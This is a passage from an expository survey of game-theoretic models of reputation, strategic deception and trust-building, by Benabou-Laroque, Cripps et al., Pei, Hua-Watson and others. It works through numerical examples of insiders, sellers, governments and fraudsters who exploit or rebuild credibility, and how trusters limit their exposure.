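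### Lies that could be mistakes

Phelan's households always know when the government has betrayed them. Sobel's truster also learns afterwards whether the advice was true, so an enemy can lie to him only once. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose information may be wrong. Its examples are company insiders and financial gurus, who can make an announcement about an asset and trade on the price change it causes. Even an honest insider is sometimes mistaken, so investors cannot be certain that a false announcement was a lie, and a dishonest insider can manipulate prices repeatedly.

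For example, suppose a share will be worth 1 or 0 with equal chances, and an insider has private information that is right 80 per cent of the time. An honest insider reports it truthfully, while a tempted one reverses it half the time. Investors think each type is equally likely, so they expect a report to be right with probability 0.65, and good news raises the price from 0.50 to 0.65. A tempted insider who has bad news can therefore announce good news and sell a share worth 0.20 on average for 0.65.

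Suppose the share then turns out to be worthless. An honest insider is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a tempted one 50 per cent, so μ falls from 0.5 to 0.29 instead of to zero. The next good report still lifts the price to 0.59, and two correct reports in a row bring μ back to 0.51, so the insider can lie again with as much effect as before.

He can't keep lying at this rate for ever, because each wrong report lowers his credibility more than a correct one raises it, and only half his reports are right. After ten correct reports out of twenty, investors put the chance that he is honest at about 1 per cent. For an honest insider with a typical record of sixteen correct, they would put it at 98 per cent. To stay credible for longer, the tempted insider has to lie less often and give up some profit.

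Benabou and Laroque take this as a reason to restrict insiders' trading when their statements are hard to verify. Such a restriction removes the gain from lying, so it does not depend on investors working out who lied.

### Using an advantage without giving it away

Anderson and Smith's *Dynamic Deception* (2013) analyzes how fast a player should exploit private information when its use gradually reveals it to the opponent. The game is purely competitive, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. It has no honest type and no mutual benefit from trust, so the results apply only to the exploitation phase of a betrayal.

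In one example, an army prepares to invade at one of two sites, and the terrain at one suits it better. The invasion starts whenever the right weather arrives. Each day the attacker divides supplies between the sites, and the defender sees the preparations only imperfectly. Sending everything to the better site is best if the right weather arrives tomorrow, but over time the defender learns from this which site to fortify.

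Anderson and Smith find that the attacker's behaviour depends on the interest rate multiplied by the variance of the noise and divided by the largest amount of supplies he can send at once. The interest rate includes the chance that the game ends at any moment. When the resulting number is large, because the defender sees poorly or the game is likely to end soon, the attacker uses his information as fully as if the game were played once. When it is small, he holds back while the defender is unsure which site to expect. Once the defender is sufficiently convinced of the wrong site, the attacker sends everything to the right one.

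The two results match the insider's problem, since noise reduces what the insider loses by exploiting, and the best time to exploit is when the other side is most mistaken. The informed player may also spend resources to create noise. Anderson and Smith mention diversions before an invasion and Enron's refusal to publish balance sheets with its earnings statements. The incentive to create noise is greatest, when their key number is small, if the other side thinks both possibilities are equally likely.

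### Why a false reputation fades

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003; published 2004) proves that a tempted player cannot pass for an honest one for ever if types are permanent and others observe behaviour only through noise. Over time, the probability that others assign to the honest type falls towards zero.

For example, suppose a seller's genuine branded shoes satisfy 90 per cent of buyers and fakes satisfy 10 per cent. Customers give her a 90 per cent chance of being honest, so μ is 0.90, and they expect a tempted seller to send fakes 2 per cent of the time. One complaint then lowers μ only to 0.89, because honest sellers get complaints too. If customers expected a tempted seller to send fakes only once in a thousand sales, a complaint would lower μ by less than 0.001. The more closely customers think the tempted type imitates the honest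 one, the less a complaint lowers μ and the more she gains by sending a fake.

However, a tempted seller whose fakes make up 2 per cent of sales satisfies 88.4 per cent of her customers instead of 90. That difference is too small to notice over fifty sales, but it typically lowers μ to 0.5 after about 1,600 sales and to 0.01 after about 5,000.

The proof is by contradiction. If μ settled above zero, customers would have stopped learning, so the two types would have to produce the same pattern of complaints. The tempted seller would therefore almost always have to send genuine shoes. But if customers expected that, they would ignore complaints, and she would start sending fakes.

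The argument fails when customers see every action exactly, because fear of exposure may keep the seller from ever sending a fake, and customers may then never learn her type. When customers see her actions only with noise, they learn her type because she keeps cheating them.

Trade can continue after a reputation vanishes. Cripps and colleagues show that play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the player's type. That game may have equilibria in which boycotts keep her fairly honest. In their example, a player who could commit to good behaviour would earn 2 per period, and one nobody trusts earns 1. If signals are right 90 per cent of the time, a very patient player whose type is known can still earn up to 1.875. But they also find an equilibrium in which cooperation very probably stops for good.

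Cripps and colleagues explain that their theorem is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 result, by which a patient enough player can expect to earn almost what she would if she could commit herself. Fudenberg and Levine measured her payoff from the start of the game, when the profitable years of good reputation still lie ahead. A customer who arrives after those years faces the seller at her worst, so he would do better to ask how long she has been trading under noisy monitoring than to rely on a theorem about her payoff over the whole game.

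Benabou and Laroque describe their insider as never fully found out, while Cripps and colleagues cite the same model as one in which his type is eventually revealed. Both descriptions are right, since μ can approach zero without ever reaching it. In the game Anderson and Smith study, the expected time until the truth is fully known is infinite.

The theorem assumes that observers can learn something whatever they themselves do. This fits the trust game badly, because customers who refuse to buy learn nothing. Phelan avoids the problem by having the government publicly announce a tax rate even when almost nobody produces.

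### Renewing the doubt

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing people's uncertainty about types. Hidden replacement does this. With a 2 per cent chance of a change each way, μ never falls below 0.02 or rises above 0.98 for long, so new evidence always matters. The possibility of replacement is also a reason to give old conduct less weight, as trust-decay rules do.

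Replacement can therefore help or harm honesty, depending on what trusters can see. It introduces betrayal if they see everything, because a tempted player with a permanent type may otherwise stay honest forever. If trusters see only noisy results, reputations die out when types are permanent, and replacement can sustain them. Phelan cites a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which some firms can choose between good and bad work and others can produce only bad work. The capable firms cannot set themselves apart in any Markov equilibrium if types are permanent, but reputation gives them a reason to do good work if types can change.

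Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, give the most general result in this line. They consider a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones and may be randomly replaced without anyone noticing. They calculate a lower bound on the payoff she can expect in equilibrium, both at the start and after any history that could occur, however bad. If players consider enough different types possible, and the discount factor approaches one and replacement becomes rare at suitable rates, both bounds approach the commitment payoff, which is the most she could earn by binding herself in advance to a strategy that the others know. These conditions hold in particular when the players meet very frequently.

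In Phelan's model, a betrayal does less damage to the government's prospects when the government and households meet more often. Just after a betrayal, those prospects are worth 92 per cent of what the government would earn by always taxing honestly with every household producing. If the two sides meet about ten times as often, so that δ is 0.99 and the chance of replacement per meeting is 0.002, regaining full trust takes eight clean meetings instead of four, but those eight take less time. The government's prospects just after a betrayal then rise to 99 per cent of the same benchmark.

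These guarantees are for the trusted party, and we can infer little from them about how trusters fare. A reputation that can always recover is most valuable to a party that intends to betray those who trust it. In the example, households that produce during the recovery are cheated half the time and gain nothing on average, while the government that has just betrayed them loses almost nothing.

*Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists two other mechanisms that economists have used to sustain reputations: competition between several long-lived players and limited memory among the short-lived ones. Limited memory can produce cycles like Phelan's, because a seller who has cheated need only behave well until her customers can no longer see the cheating. In a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, such cycles occur in every equilibrium. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds the opposite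 when customers have short memories and do not know the exact order of a seller's past actions. In that case, a seller never gains by exploiting her reputation and restoring it later, and a patient seller behaves well almost all the time.

That result requires, among other things, that good conduct become relatively more attractive to the seller as customers trust her more. The reverse is true in the trust game, because a seller with more orders has more to gain by cheating. The models with cycles are a closer fit for a marketplace seller or a government that can confiscate.

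## Theory: when everyone is known to gain from betrayal

In most of the models so far, customers believed there was at least a small chance that the seller was an honest type who would never cheat. Many people would doubt that about a business, since almost any seller saves money by keeping a payment and shipping nothing. Pei's model, which supplies the payoffs in the running example, has no honest type. Everyone knows that every seller gains by cheating a customer who has paid, but only the seller knows how much it gains.

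A seller's type is now her cost of honouring, θ, which never changes. As before, each customer buys once and sees every earlier outcome. In this example, a low-cost seller has θ = 0.2 and a high-cost seller has θ = 0.6. With b = c = 1, the trust cutoff is 1/2. A seller's reputation, μ, is the probability customers assign to her being the low-cost type. The game has no last period because, without an honest type, all trade would again unravel from a known last period.

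Payoffs in this section are per-period averages, calculated as the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ. Trading honestly forever is then worth 0.8 to the low-cost seller and 0.4 to the high-cost seller.

### What a binding promise would be worth

Suppose a seller could publicly commit to honouring a fixed share of sales, chosen at random. Customers would buy as long as that share was at least the trust cutoff, γ (gamma). Each additional sale she honoured would cost her θ and win no extra customers, so she would choose exactly γ and earn 1 − γθ. This is her commitment payoff, which is 0.9 for the low-cost seller and 0.7 for the high-cost one.

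Without the binding promise, customers see whether she shipped but not the odds with which she decided. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Maskin, Kreps and Fudenberg, 1990) showed that this changes what a long-lived player can earn. Suppose everyone knows that a seller has θ = 0.2. No customer buys unless he expects some chance of honest service, so honouring must be one of her best choices whenever somebody buys. She would therefore earn just as much by always honouring, which earns at most 0.8. By the same argument, she could earn at most 0.4 if everyone knew that θ = 0.6.

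### The formula

When customers are unsure of her type and she is patient enough, Pei proves that the highest equilibrium payoff of a seller with cost θ is

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that customers think possible. A patient seller can get as close to this as she likes, and one equilibrium can do so for both types at once.

| | Low cost (0.2) | High cost (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
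| Commitment payoff | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Highest equilibrium payoff if cost is private | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Highest equilibrium payoff if everyone knows her cost | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The expression before the multiplication sign is the commitment payoff. Pei calls the fraction after it the purchasing probability, which here is 0.8/0.9, or eight-ninths. It is below one because even the low-cost seller gains from betrayal. She has no better type to imitate, so private information cannot raise her payoff above 0.8. If she honours half her sales, she averages 0.9 per sale, so customers can buy only eight-ninths of the time. A high-cost seller who behaves the same way averages 0.7 per sale, which gives her a payoff of 0.62 at that purchasing probability.

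If the low-cost seller honoured a larger share of sales, customers could buy more often, but the high-cost seller would earn less. At 75 per cent, customers could buy 94 per cent of the time and the high-cost seller would earn 0.52. At 100 per cent, customers could always buy and she would earn 0.4.

The ceiling depends on the lowest possible cost but not on how common that cost is. If only one seller in a million had θ = 0.2, the ceiling would be the same, although the high-cost seller might need far more patience to approach it. As the lowest cost falls towards zero, the ceiling approaches the commitment payoff. It is 0.696 for the high-cost seller when the lowest cost is 0.01, but only 0.47 when the lowest cost is 0.5. The ceiling also depends on customers' stakes. If they stood to lose nine times what they could gain, it would be 0.45, barely above the 0.4 the high-cost seller would get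 if they knew her cost.

### Why she can't earn more

Let h be the share of periods, weighted by discounting, in which a high-cost seller honours a sale, and l the share in which she betrays the buyer. She earns 0.4h + l.

The low-cost seller could copy the high-cost seller's whole plan and earn 0.8h + l. In equilibrium this can't exceed 0.8, or the low-cost seller would switch to that plan. Customers also limit the mix, because they learn from the record. Their forecasts of a seller's behaviour are badly wrong in only a limited number of periods, which hardly matter to a patient seller. In all other periods they buy only if the high-cost seller honours at least about half the time, so l can't noticeably exceed h. The best she can do within both limits is h = l = 4/9, with no sale in the remaining ninth of periods.

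Customers who meet her therefore break even on average. If they knew her cost, there would be an equilibrium where she always ships, earning 0.4 per period while they earn 1. Compared with that equilibrium, keeping her cost secret raises her payoff by 0.22 and lowers theirs by 1.

### Building, milking and rebuilding

To reach 0.62, a high-cost seller has to cheat repeatedly, and each betrayal could reveal information about her cost. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, the low-cost seller cheats almost as often, so cheating does little to distinguish the two.

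The game starts in an active phase, in which customers always buy. Suppose μ starts at 0.5, the low-cost seller honours with probability 0.505 and the high-cost seller with probability 0.495. An honoured sale then raises μ to 0.505 and a betrayal lowers it to 0.495. In Pei's construction, later steps are proportional to the distance between μ and a floor. If the floor is 0.4, each honoured sale increases that distance by 5 per cent and each betrayal reduces it by 5 per cent. The overall chance that the seller honours a sale never drops below one-half, so customers keep buying.

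After 36 honoured sales in a row, μ reaches 0.979, and one more would take it to 1. At that point the high-cost seller cheats for certain, while the low-cost seller still randomises. The betrayal lowers μ only to 0.950. One honoured sale brings it back to 0.978, and the seller can cheat again. If customers believed that the good type never cheats, as households do in Phelan's model, a single betrayal would cut μ to its minimum.

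With these numbers, a high-cost seller has at most about a 2 per cent chance of ever reaching a reputation of 0.979, so she does most of her cheating at a middling reputation, when customers expect either type to cheat about half the time.

The steps have to be small. With steps of 5 per cent, a seller can keep her reputation steady by honouring 51 per cent of her sales. With steps of 25 per cent, she would have to honour 56 per cent, so she could cheat less often.

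### A limited stock of betrayals

Both types would cheat every time if cheating had no future consequences. Pei's equilibrium in effect gives the seller stocks of betrayals, honoured sales and periods in which nobody buys, with the betrayals amounting to about four-ninths of her discounted future. For most of the active phase, both types are indifferent about when to cheat, because cheating today means giving up an equally valuable betrayal later.

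When the stock runs out, play enters what Pei calls the absorbing phase. Both types now behave identically, so customers learn nothing more. Play follows a fixed sequence in which each period has either an honoured sale or no sale, and a seller who cheats loses every later customer.

Suppose a seller cheats everyone from the start. Setting aside small adjustments near the end, she runs out of betrayals after a stretch worth four-ninths of her future, which is nearly 590 periods if δ is 0.999. From then on customers buy in only four periods out of five, and she has to ship every time. A high-cost seller gets

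4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62,

the same as if she had spread her cheating out. The lost sales at the end cancel the early gains.

A seller who reaches μ = 1 also enters the absorbing phase, but on better terms. If she has never cheated, every later customer buys and she always ships. The low-cost seller accepts this outcome because it is worth 0.8 to her, but it is worth only 0.4 to the high-cost seller, so she cheats just before reaching μ = 1.

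The cycle of building and milking therefore stops eventually, whereas the government in Phelan's model keeps betraying people forever. The cycle may last a very long time, because the active phase lengthens without limit as the seller becomes more patient.

The randomness can come from how the work turns out, without the player choosing at random. In a longer version of the paper, Pei describes a contractor who chooses how much effort to put in, at a cost proportional to the effort. Half effort produces good work half the time, and customers see only the work. The formula for the highest payoffs is the same.

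The construction depends on strong assumptions about customers. In the example, they would keep buying after hundreds of betrayals in a row, because they know each type's odds and how much of the stock is left. Pei points to studies of online markets in which one recent bad rating hardly affected the sales or prices of a seller with many good ones. This is consistent with a reputation that wears down gradually, but customers would react the same way if they attributed some bad ratings to accident.

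### Why no type can stick to one habit

Pei also proves that in every equilibrium close to the ceiling, each type is more likely to cheat after some histories where customers might buy than after others.

A low-cost seller who always honoured with the same probability, say one-half, would be willing to do so only if cheating every time were also one of her best plans. The high-cost seller gains more from each betrayal, so she would then cheat every time. Customers would soon recognise the pattern and stop buying from her, and her payoff would be close to zero instead of 0.62.

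If the high-cost seller randomised every time, honouring every sale would be one of her best plans. The low-cost seller, who gives up less by honouring, would then honour every sale. The first betrayal would prove that the seller had high costs, and from then on she could earn at most 0.4.

Habits without randomness fail for similar reasons. A seller who always cheats soon has no customers, and a high-cost seller who always ships earns no more than 0.4. If the low-cost seller always ships, the high-cost seller reveals her cost the first time she cheats. The result holds even if the low-cost seller's cost is zero, in which case she earns the same in any one period whether she ships or cheats.

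With more than two types, the working paper derives a prediction that researchers could check against a single seller's record. If a seller with θ = 0.4 is added to the example, then in any equilibrium near the ceiling, about 44 per cent of periods end in an honoured sale, 44 per cent in a betrayal and 11 per cent in no sale, again weighted by discounting. These shares are the same whichever of her best plans she follows. A larger share of periods without sales would indicate that the lowest cost that customers consider possible is higher. The check works only if the market has settled on an equilibrium close to the seller's best, which the model does not guarantee.

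### If some sellers are mechanically honest

The older approach assumes a commitment type, a player who follows a fixed rule whatever the consequences. The honest type from the earlier sections is the simplest example. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that such types put a lower bound on a patient player's payoff. If there is any chance that she is committed to her best fixed action, she earns in every equilibrium at least an amount that approaches the commitment payoff for that action as δ approaches 1.

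*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates the result with a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. A customer is willing to buy the expensive product only if he thinks high effort is at least as likely as low effort. When he buys it, the firm earns 2 with high effort and 3 with low effort. When he buys the cheap one, the firm earns 0 with high effort and 1 with low effort. If everyone knows that the firm is an ordinary profit-maximiser, a patient firm can earn anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium.

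Now suppose customers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is a committed type, which always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can copy that behaviour. A customer buys the cheap product only if he thinks high effort is no more than 50 per cent likely, so seeing high effort then at least doubles the probability that the firm is committed. That can happen at most nine times before the probability passes one-half, after which every customer buys the expensive product. Even if all nine doubtful customers come first, the firm earns at least 2δ⁹, which is 1.83 at δ = 0.99 and 1.98 at δ = 0.999. It must earn at least this much in any equilibrium, because it could always switch to this plan.

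The guarantee doesn't help an impatient firm. At δ = 0.9, the plan secures only 0.77, less than the 1 the firm can always get by making no effort. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the 1989 result relies heavily on the long-lived player expecting, with high probability, to play a very large number of periods.

The guarantee also fails in the trust game, however patient the seller is. Customers in Mailath's model see the firm's effort whichever product they buy, but customers in the trust game learn nothing when they refuse to buy. They may therefore refuse for ever if they give the honest type a probability below the trust cutoff. Levine and Fudenberg recognised that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because other players may be unable to tell different strategies apart.

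Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the analysis to noisy observation and randomised commitments. If others can statistically identify the player's strategy from the outcomes they see, the lowest and highest payoffs she can get both approach her commitment payoff. Suppose some sellers mechanically honoured each sale with a probability slightly above one half, and customers could see how each seller would have acted even when they did not buy. A patient high-cost seller could then count on a payoff of almost 0.7.

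Pei's ceiling of 0.62 is lower because even the best available seller needs a reason to honour, while a commitment type does not. Pei shows that nobody with ordinary preferences would behave like the randomising commitment type, because a seller who randomises at every point the game can reach must be indifferent between all three outcomes. That would mean shipping costs her nothing and she gains nothing from a sale.

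Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, are more optimistic about explaining commitment types. They prove that for any fixed plan, such as tit-for-tat, one can describe a "twin" who only maximises the sum of his payoffs but whose beliefs make that plan his only reasonable choice. The twin thinks he may be facing one of various unusual opponents, and he chooses his plan with them in mind because he believes his choice makes little difference against anyone else. These opponents can be so improbable that the rest of the game hardly changes.

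The construction relies on players not knowing their own payoffs, which is implausible for sellers who know their costs. It also requires that payoffs could differ substantially from the standard ones. Weinstein and Yildiz show that if all the possible payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are close enough to the standard ones, both players defect in every round, as they would with no uncertainty. Pei's model is more realistic, since its sellers know their costs and all rank the outcomes in the same order, but to achieve this Pei gives up the fixed end date.

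### Worse equilibria and more patient customers

The high-cost seller's equilibrium payoff can range from zero to 0.62. She gets zero in the equilibrium without trade, which no belief about her costs can rule out because neither type is committed to shipping regardless of the consequences. In another equilibrium, both types always ship and customers always buy, which gives the low-cost seller her maximum of 0.8 and the high-cost seller 0.4. The theory does not determine which equilibrium a market would reach. Customers would much prefer the one with honest trade, in which the high-cost seller never gains by hiding her costs.

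Pei's customers each buy once and consider only that purchase. A customer who came back might accept a likely loss now to learn about the seller or to get better treatment later. Pei shows that the ceiling still roughly applies to a single returning customer who cares very little about the future. The constructed equilibrium remains an equilibrium however much the customer cares about the future, but Pei does not rule out that the seller could do better when the customer cares more. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* finds that, in models with commitment types, the lowest payoff a player can count on is generally smaller against a long-lived opponent, such as a returning customer, than against a series of short-lived ones.

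Customers also see the whole record, and *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* finds quite different behaviour when they see only its latest part.

### When betrayal might be an emergency

The later paper *Building Trust in Government* (Acharya, Grillo and Pei, 2021) brings back a mechanically trustworthy type but lets the government pass off betrayal as a response to real need. Citizens decide whether to invest, and the government can then tax their returns at a low or a high rate. In normal times, citizens want low taxes and the government wants high ones. In a crisis, both want high taxes because the government needs the money. Only the government knows whether there is a crisis, although citizens find out afterwards if it fails to deal with one.

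In an example with invented numbers, a crisis occurs in 10 per cent of periods. Investing costs a citizen 0.3 and produces 1, of which the government takes half with low taxes and all with high taxes. If the government has no funds in a crisis, the citizen loses 1. When citizens know that the government is self-interested, it can earn at most 0.40 per period, because they have to punish every high tax, including the justified ones. If they give some probability to a benevolent government that raises taxes only in a crisis, a patient self-interested government can earn up to 0.56, which is still below its commitment payoff of 0.70.

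How quickly the government can repair its reputation explains the figure of 0.56. When citizens are just willing to invest, a high tax cuts the odds that the government is benevolent to a sixth of their previous value, and a low tax multiplies them by 2.25. A little more than two periods of low taxes therefore make up for one of high taxes, so the government can impose high taxes about 31 per cent of the time without its reputation declining over the long run. Real crises account for 10 of those 31 percentage points, and the rest are betrayals that citizens cannot tell apart from real crises.

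If everyone could see the crises, a patient government could earn no more than about 0.45, even if citizens thought it might be benevolent. The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody invests, as long as citizens think a benevolent government is unlikely. But Acharya and colleagues show that in the government's best equilibrium, citizens invest more often than they could in any equilibrium if they knew the government was self-interested, and the combined payoff of citizens and government is higher.

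## Theory: starting with small stakes

In most of the models so far, a customer could only buy or refuse. Real customers can also decide how much to order, and a small first order limits what a dishonest seller can take. It may also lead her to cheat sooner, because a seller who expects orders to stay small has little reason to wait. The truster now controls the stakes, whereas in Sobel's model chance set the importance of each decision, so the adviser could wait for an important one before lying.

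### How fast orders can grow

Suppose one regular customer places an order every period and leaves for good if the seller betrays him. The size of the order scales every payoff in the running example up or down. Let s be the size of this order and s′ the size of the next, with a full-size order equal to 1. A seller who betrays now gets s. One who honours this order and betrays on the next gets s(1 − θ) + δs′. Waiting is better when

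s′/s > θ/δ.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, derive an equivalent rule for a trust game in which the truster chooses the size of each transaction. As in the endless game, a seller whose θ is no higher than δ has no reason to betray while orders hold steady or grow. A seller with θ above δ will betray at some point, and the customer's schedule determines when.

A fraudster who has no stock and can fill an order only by buying the goods elsewhere for 20 per cent more than the customer paid has a θ of 1.2. She loses money on every honest sale, so she makes one only to get a bigger order later. If δ is 0.96, she fills an order only when the next one will be more than 1.25 times as large.

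The customer values the goods at 10 per cent more than their price, so b = 0.1 and c = 1. His first order is a tenth of full size. If orders grow by 20 per cent a period, the fraudster gets 0.1 by keeping the first payment and only −0.02 + 0.96 × 0.12, or about 0.095, by waiting for the second. So she betrays at once, and the customer loses a tenth of what a full-size betrayal would cost him. The table compares this with faster schedules, ignoring discounting in the last two columns.

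| Growth in orders | Fraudster betrays in period | Size of that order | Customer's net loss | Gain forgone if the seller is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent a period | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 30 per cent a period | 9 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 50 per cent a period | 7 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Full size from period 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Full size from period 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At 30 per cent growth, she strikes one order short of full size, because the last increase would be only 23 per cent.

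### What caution costs

If the seller is honest, the 20 per cent schedule keeps orders below full size for 13 periods, and the customer forgoes gains equal to those from about eight full-size orders. The schedule is better for the customer than placing full-size orders from the start only if he puts the chance that the seller is honest below about 52 per cent.

Slow growth can be a mistake even against a fraudster. If the goods were worth twice their price to the customer, he would gain 2.39 from the eight orders she filled on the 30 per cent schedule and lose 0.82 on the ninth, for a net gain of 1.57. On the 20 per cent schedule, he would lose 0.10. When growth is just fast enough to make her wait, her waiting harms him only if c(θ − 1) exceeds b. Exposing a fraudster early is therefore most useful to trusters who gain little from each honoured deal and could lose a lot from a betrayal,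 such as a lender earning a small margin on a large loan.

A very suspicious customer can start with even smaller orders. Adding another 25 per cent step at the start of the schedule cuts the fraudster's first payment by a fifth, but delays full-size trade by only one period, which reduces its value by 4 per cent. Even if only one seller in a hundred is honest, the customer gains on average by starting at about 1 per cent of full size and raising orders by just under 25 per cent each period for 20 periods. If he could place only full-size orders, he would need at least a 29 per cent chance that the seller was honest.

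Hua and Watson prove a similar result for partners with many different levels of temptation, all with θ below 1. Some trust is possible however rare reliable partners are, as long as some exist and the truster can start with small enough stakes. In the ten-period game, by contrast, customers who were too suspicious never traded and so never learned whether they were right.

The case for starting small assumes that a small transaction can do only a small amount of harm. But a cleaner who needs the house keys for a one-hour trial could steal everything in the house on the first visit.

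### When each side doubts the other

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999; journal version 2002) models a partnership in which either side could betray the other. The two partners jointly set the stakes over time, and each privately knows whether he or she is a good or a bad type. Two good types could cooperate indefinitely if they recognised each other, but a bad type will eventually betray. Watson finds that good types can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic both partners are at first. In the most efficient equilibria, the partners generally start with small stakes and bad types reveal themselves quickly.

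The stakes can rise faster when each side doubts the other, because a fraudster who waits may become a victim herself. Suppose she sees a 10 per cent chance each period that her partner will betray her. If both betray at once, neither gains anything, and if she honours while her partner betrays, she loses as much as a successful betrayal would have brought her. With θ = 1.2 and δ = 0.96, she would wait only if the stakes were going to rise by more than 52 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without this risk.

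### The temptation to speed up

A truster who has just seen good behaviour will want to raise the stakes faster than he planned. On the 20 per cent schedule, every fraudster keeps the first payment without delivering, so a customer who receives his first order knows that the seller is honest and has no reason to keep the next order small. But a fraudster who expects him to place a full-size order next can get −0.02 + 0.96 = 0.94 by waiting, so she fills the first order too. The customer then learns nothing from the delivery, and he loses almost as much as if he had taken no precautions.

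The customer therefore needs a way to keep himself to the schedule. A bank might set credit limits for new borrowers that its branch managers cannot override. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners can stick to a plan even after they have learned enough to want a different one. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) lets them revise it. A strong condition that rules out plans the partners would later want to change still selects a single equilibrium, in which they start small. But the bad types reveal themselves more slowly.

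Hua and Watson examine this problem with a truster who alone controls the schedule and can change it in any period. He may jump ahead to higher stakes, as the customer above wanted to, or stall at the current level. If every fraudster were waiting until period 30 to betray him, he would want to stall at period 29. A schedule can survive both temptations only if fraudsters betray a few at a time. Enough fraudsters then always remain to make jumping ahead risky, but too few are about to betray him in any one period to make stalling worthwhile.

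In the running example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the seller is honest and that any dishonest seller has θ = 1.2. A schedule that meets Hua and Watson's conditions starts at about 4 per cent of full size, grows by 25 per cent a period and reaches full size in period 15. The fraudster is indifferent about when to betray, and until the orders reach full size, each has about a one-in-seven chance of ending in betrayal. Only about 2 per cent of fraudsters last that long. Starting small still protects the customer, who can expect to gain 0.09 from the whole relationship. He could expect 0.13 if he could bind himself to the best schedule that makes every fraudster betray at once, so the temptation to speed up reduces his gain by almost a third.

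With many levels of temptation, the most tempted partners betray first. The stakes can grow quickly while those partners remain, because they would not delay betrayal even for a large increase, but growth must slow as the less tempted ones become the main concern. Hua and Watson show that as the periods become very short, only one path for the stakes remains. At every point on it, the truster is exactly as well off as if he could deal at the current scale for ever with someone certain to honour his trust, because the gains he expects from larger dealings are offset by the losses he expects from betrayal.

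That path can be extremely slow. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent a year and the truster loses one year's gains from honest trade in a full-scale betrayal. A third of partners are reliable, because betrayal is worth less to them than ten years of honest trade. For the rest, its value is spread evenly between just over ten years and 30 years of honest trade. Under Hua and Watson's formula, the relationship starts at 30 per cent of full scale and reaches 80 per cent after 24 years, but takes 83 years to reach 100 per cent. Most of the delay serves to expose partners who are almost reliable. If only a fifth of partners are reliable, the relationship starts at 17 per cent and takes 149 years to reach full scale. If a third are reliable but betrayal is worth up to 60 years of trade to the others, the starting scale is still 30 per cent, but the climb takes only about 44 years because fewer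 of the unreliable partners are close to reliable.

The stakes also depend on who controls the schedule. Hua and Watson say that if the trusted party could dictate changes, the stakes would start higher and then rise at a rate that left the truster with no expected gain until the last bad type had betrayed him.

Hua and Watson apply the model to venture capitalists, who often fund a company in stages. The model predicts smaller first investments and a longer wait before a public offering in industries where investors find it hard to judge a founder's conduct. Hua and Watson cite two studies of staged financing that are consistent with this prediction. The same pattern could arise without any fear of betrayal. In a model by Rauch and Watson, which Hua and Watson also describe, neither partner hides anything, but starting small can be best because both are unsure whether the venture will work.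 Laboratory experiments, described later, can separate the two explanations more clearly.

### Partners who can leave and start again

A small first order limits a fraudster's total gain only if her first betrayal ends her career. If she can find a new customer every period who has not heard about the others, she can take 0.1 from each. These gains are together worth 0.1/(1 − 0.96) = 2.5, more than a single full-size betrayal.

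*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) models a large society in which strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, either partner can end the relationship and look for someone new. Nobody knows how a new partner behaved in the past. A worker who shirks and then changes jobs, or a borrower who defaults and moves to another city, is in roughly this position.

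In one example, each partner gets 55 per round from mutual cooperation and nothing from mutual defection. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 60, and the victim loses 1. Each player has a 95 per cent chance of surviving to the next round. If everyone else cooperated from the first meeting, a player who cheated each new partner and left would average 60 per round instead of 55. Universal cooperation from the first round therefore cannot last.

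Partners can solve the problem by staying together but both defecting for a set number of trust-building periods, then cooperating until one of them cheats. A cheater has to go through these unproductive periods again with the next partner. In a 2005 draft, *Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call what a cheater gives up "trust capital". In the example, one trust-building period is enough, and it lowers everyone's average payoff from 55 to 49.6. If the payoff from cheating were 165 instead of 60, partners would need three periods, and the average would fall to about 40.

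Two new partners would both like to skip the trust-building stage, but if all new partners did so, cheating would become worthwhile again. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara find that when strangers can talk before they play, the only arrangement that survives is the one with the shortest trust-building stage that still deters cheating. Information from outside the relationship can shorten this stage further. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, former partners can write references for each other, and the existence of these references shortens the stage even though nobody can verify their contents.

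A society can also do better than universal caution by tolerating some exploitation. Although all the players in the example have the same preferences and opportunities, they can settle into a stable mix in which nearly nine in ten cooperate at once and the others defect in their first round with anyone new. When the two kinds meet, the cautious player exploits the trusting one and they part. A trusting player who meets another takes care to keep that partner, because leaving means risking a bad match. Everyone averages about 54, almost as much as under full cooperation. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2010), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Games with Social Norms*, extend the model to different degrees of cooperation and find a similarly robust mix of cooperators and players who always cheat and leave. Some exploitation may therefore persist in a healthy market, so its presence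 alone does not show that the market's safeguards have failed.

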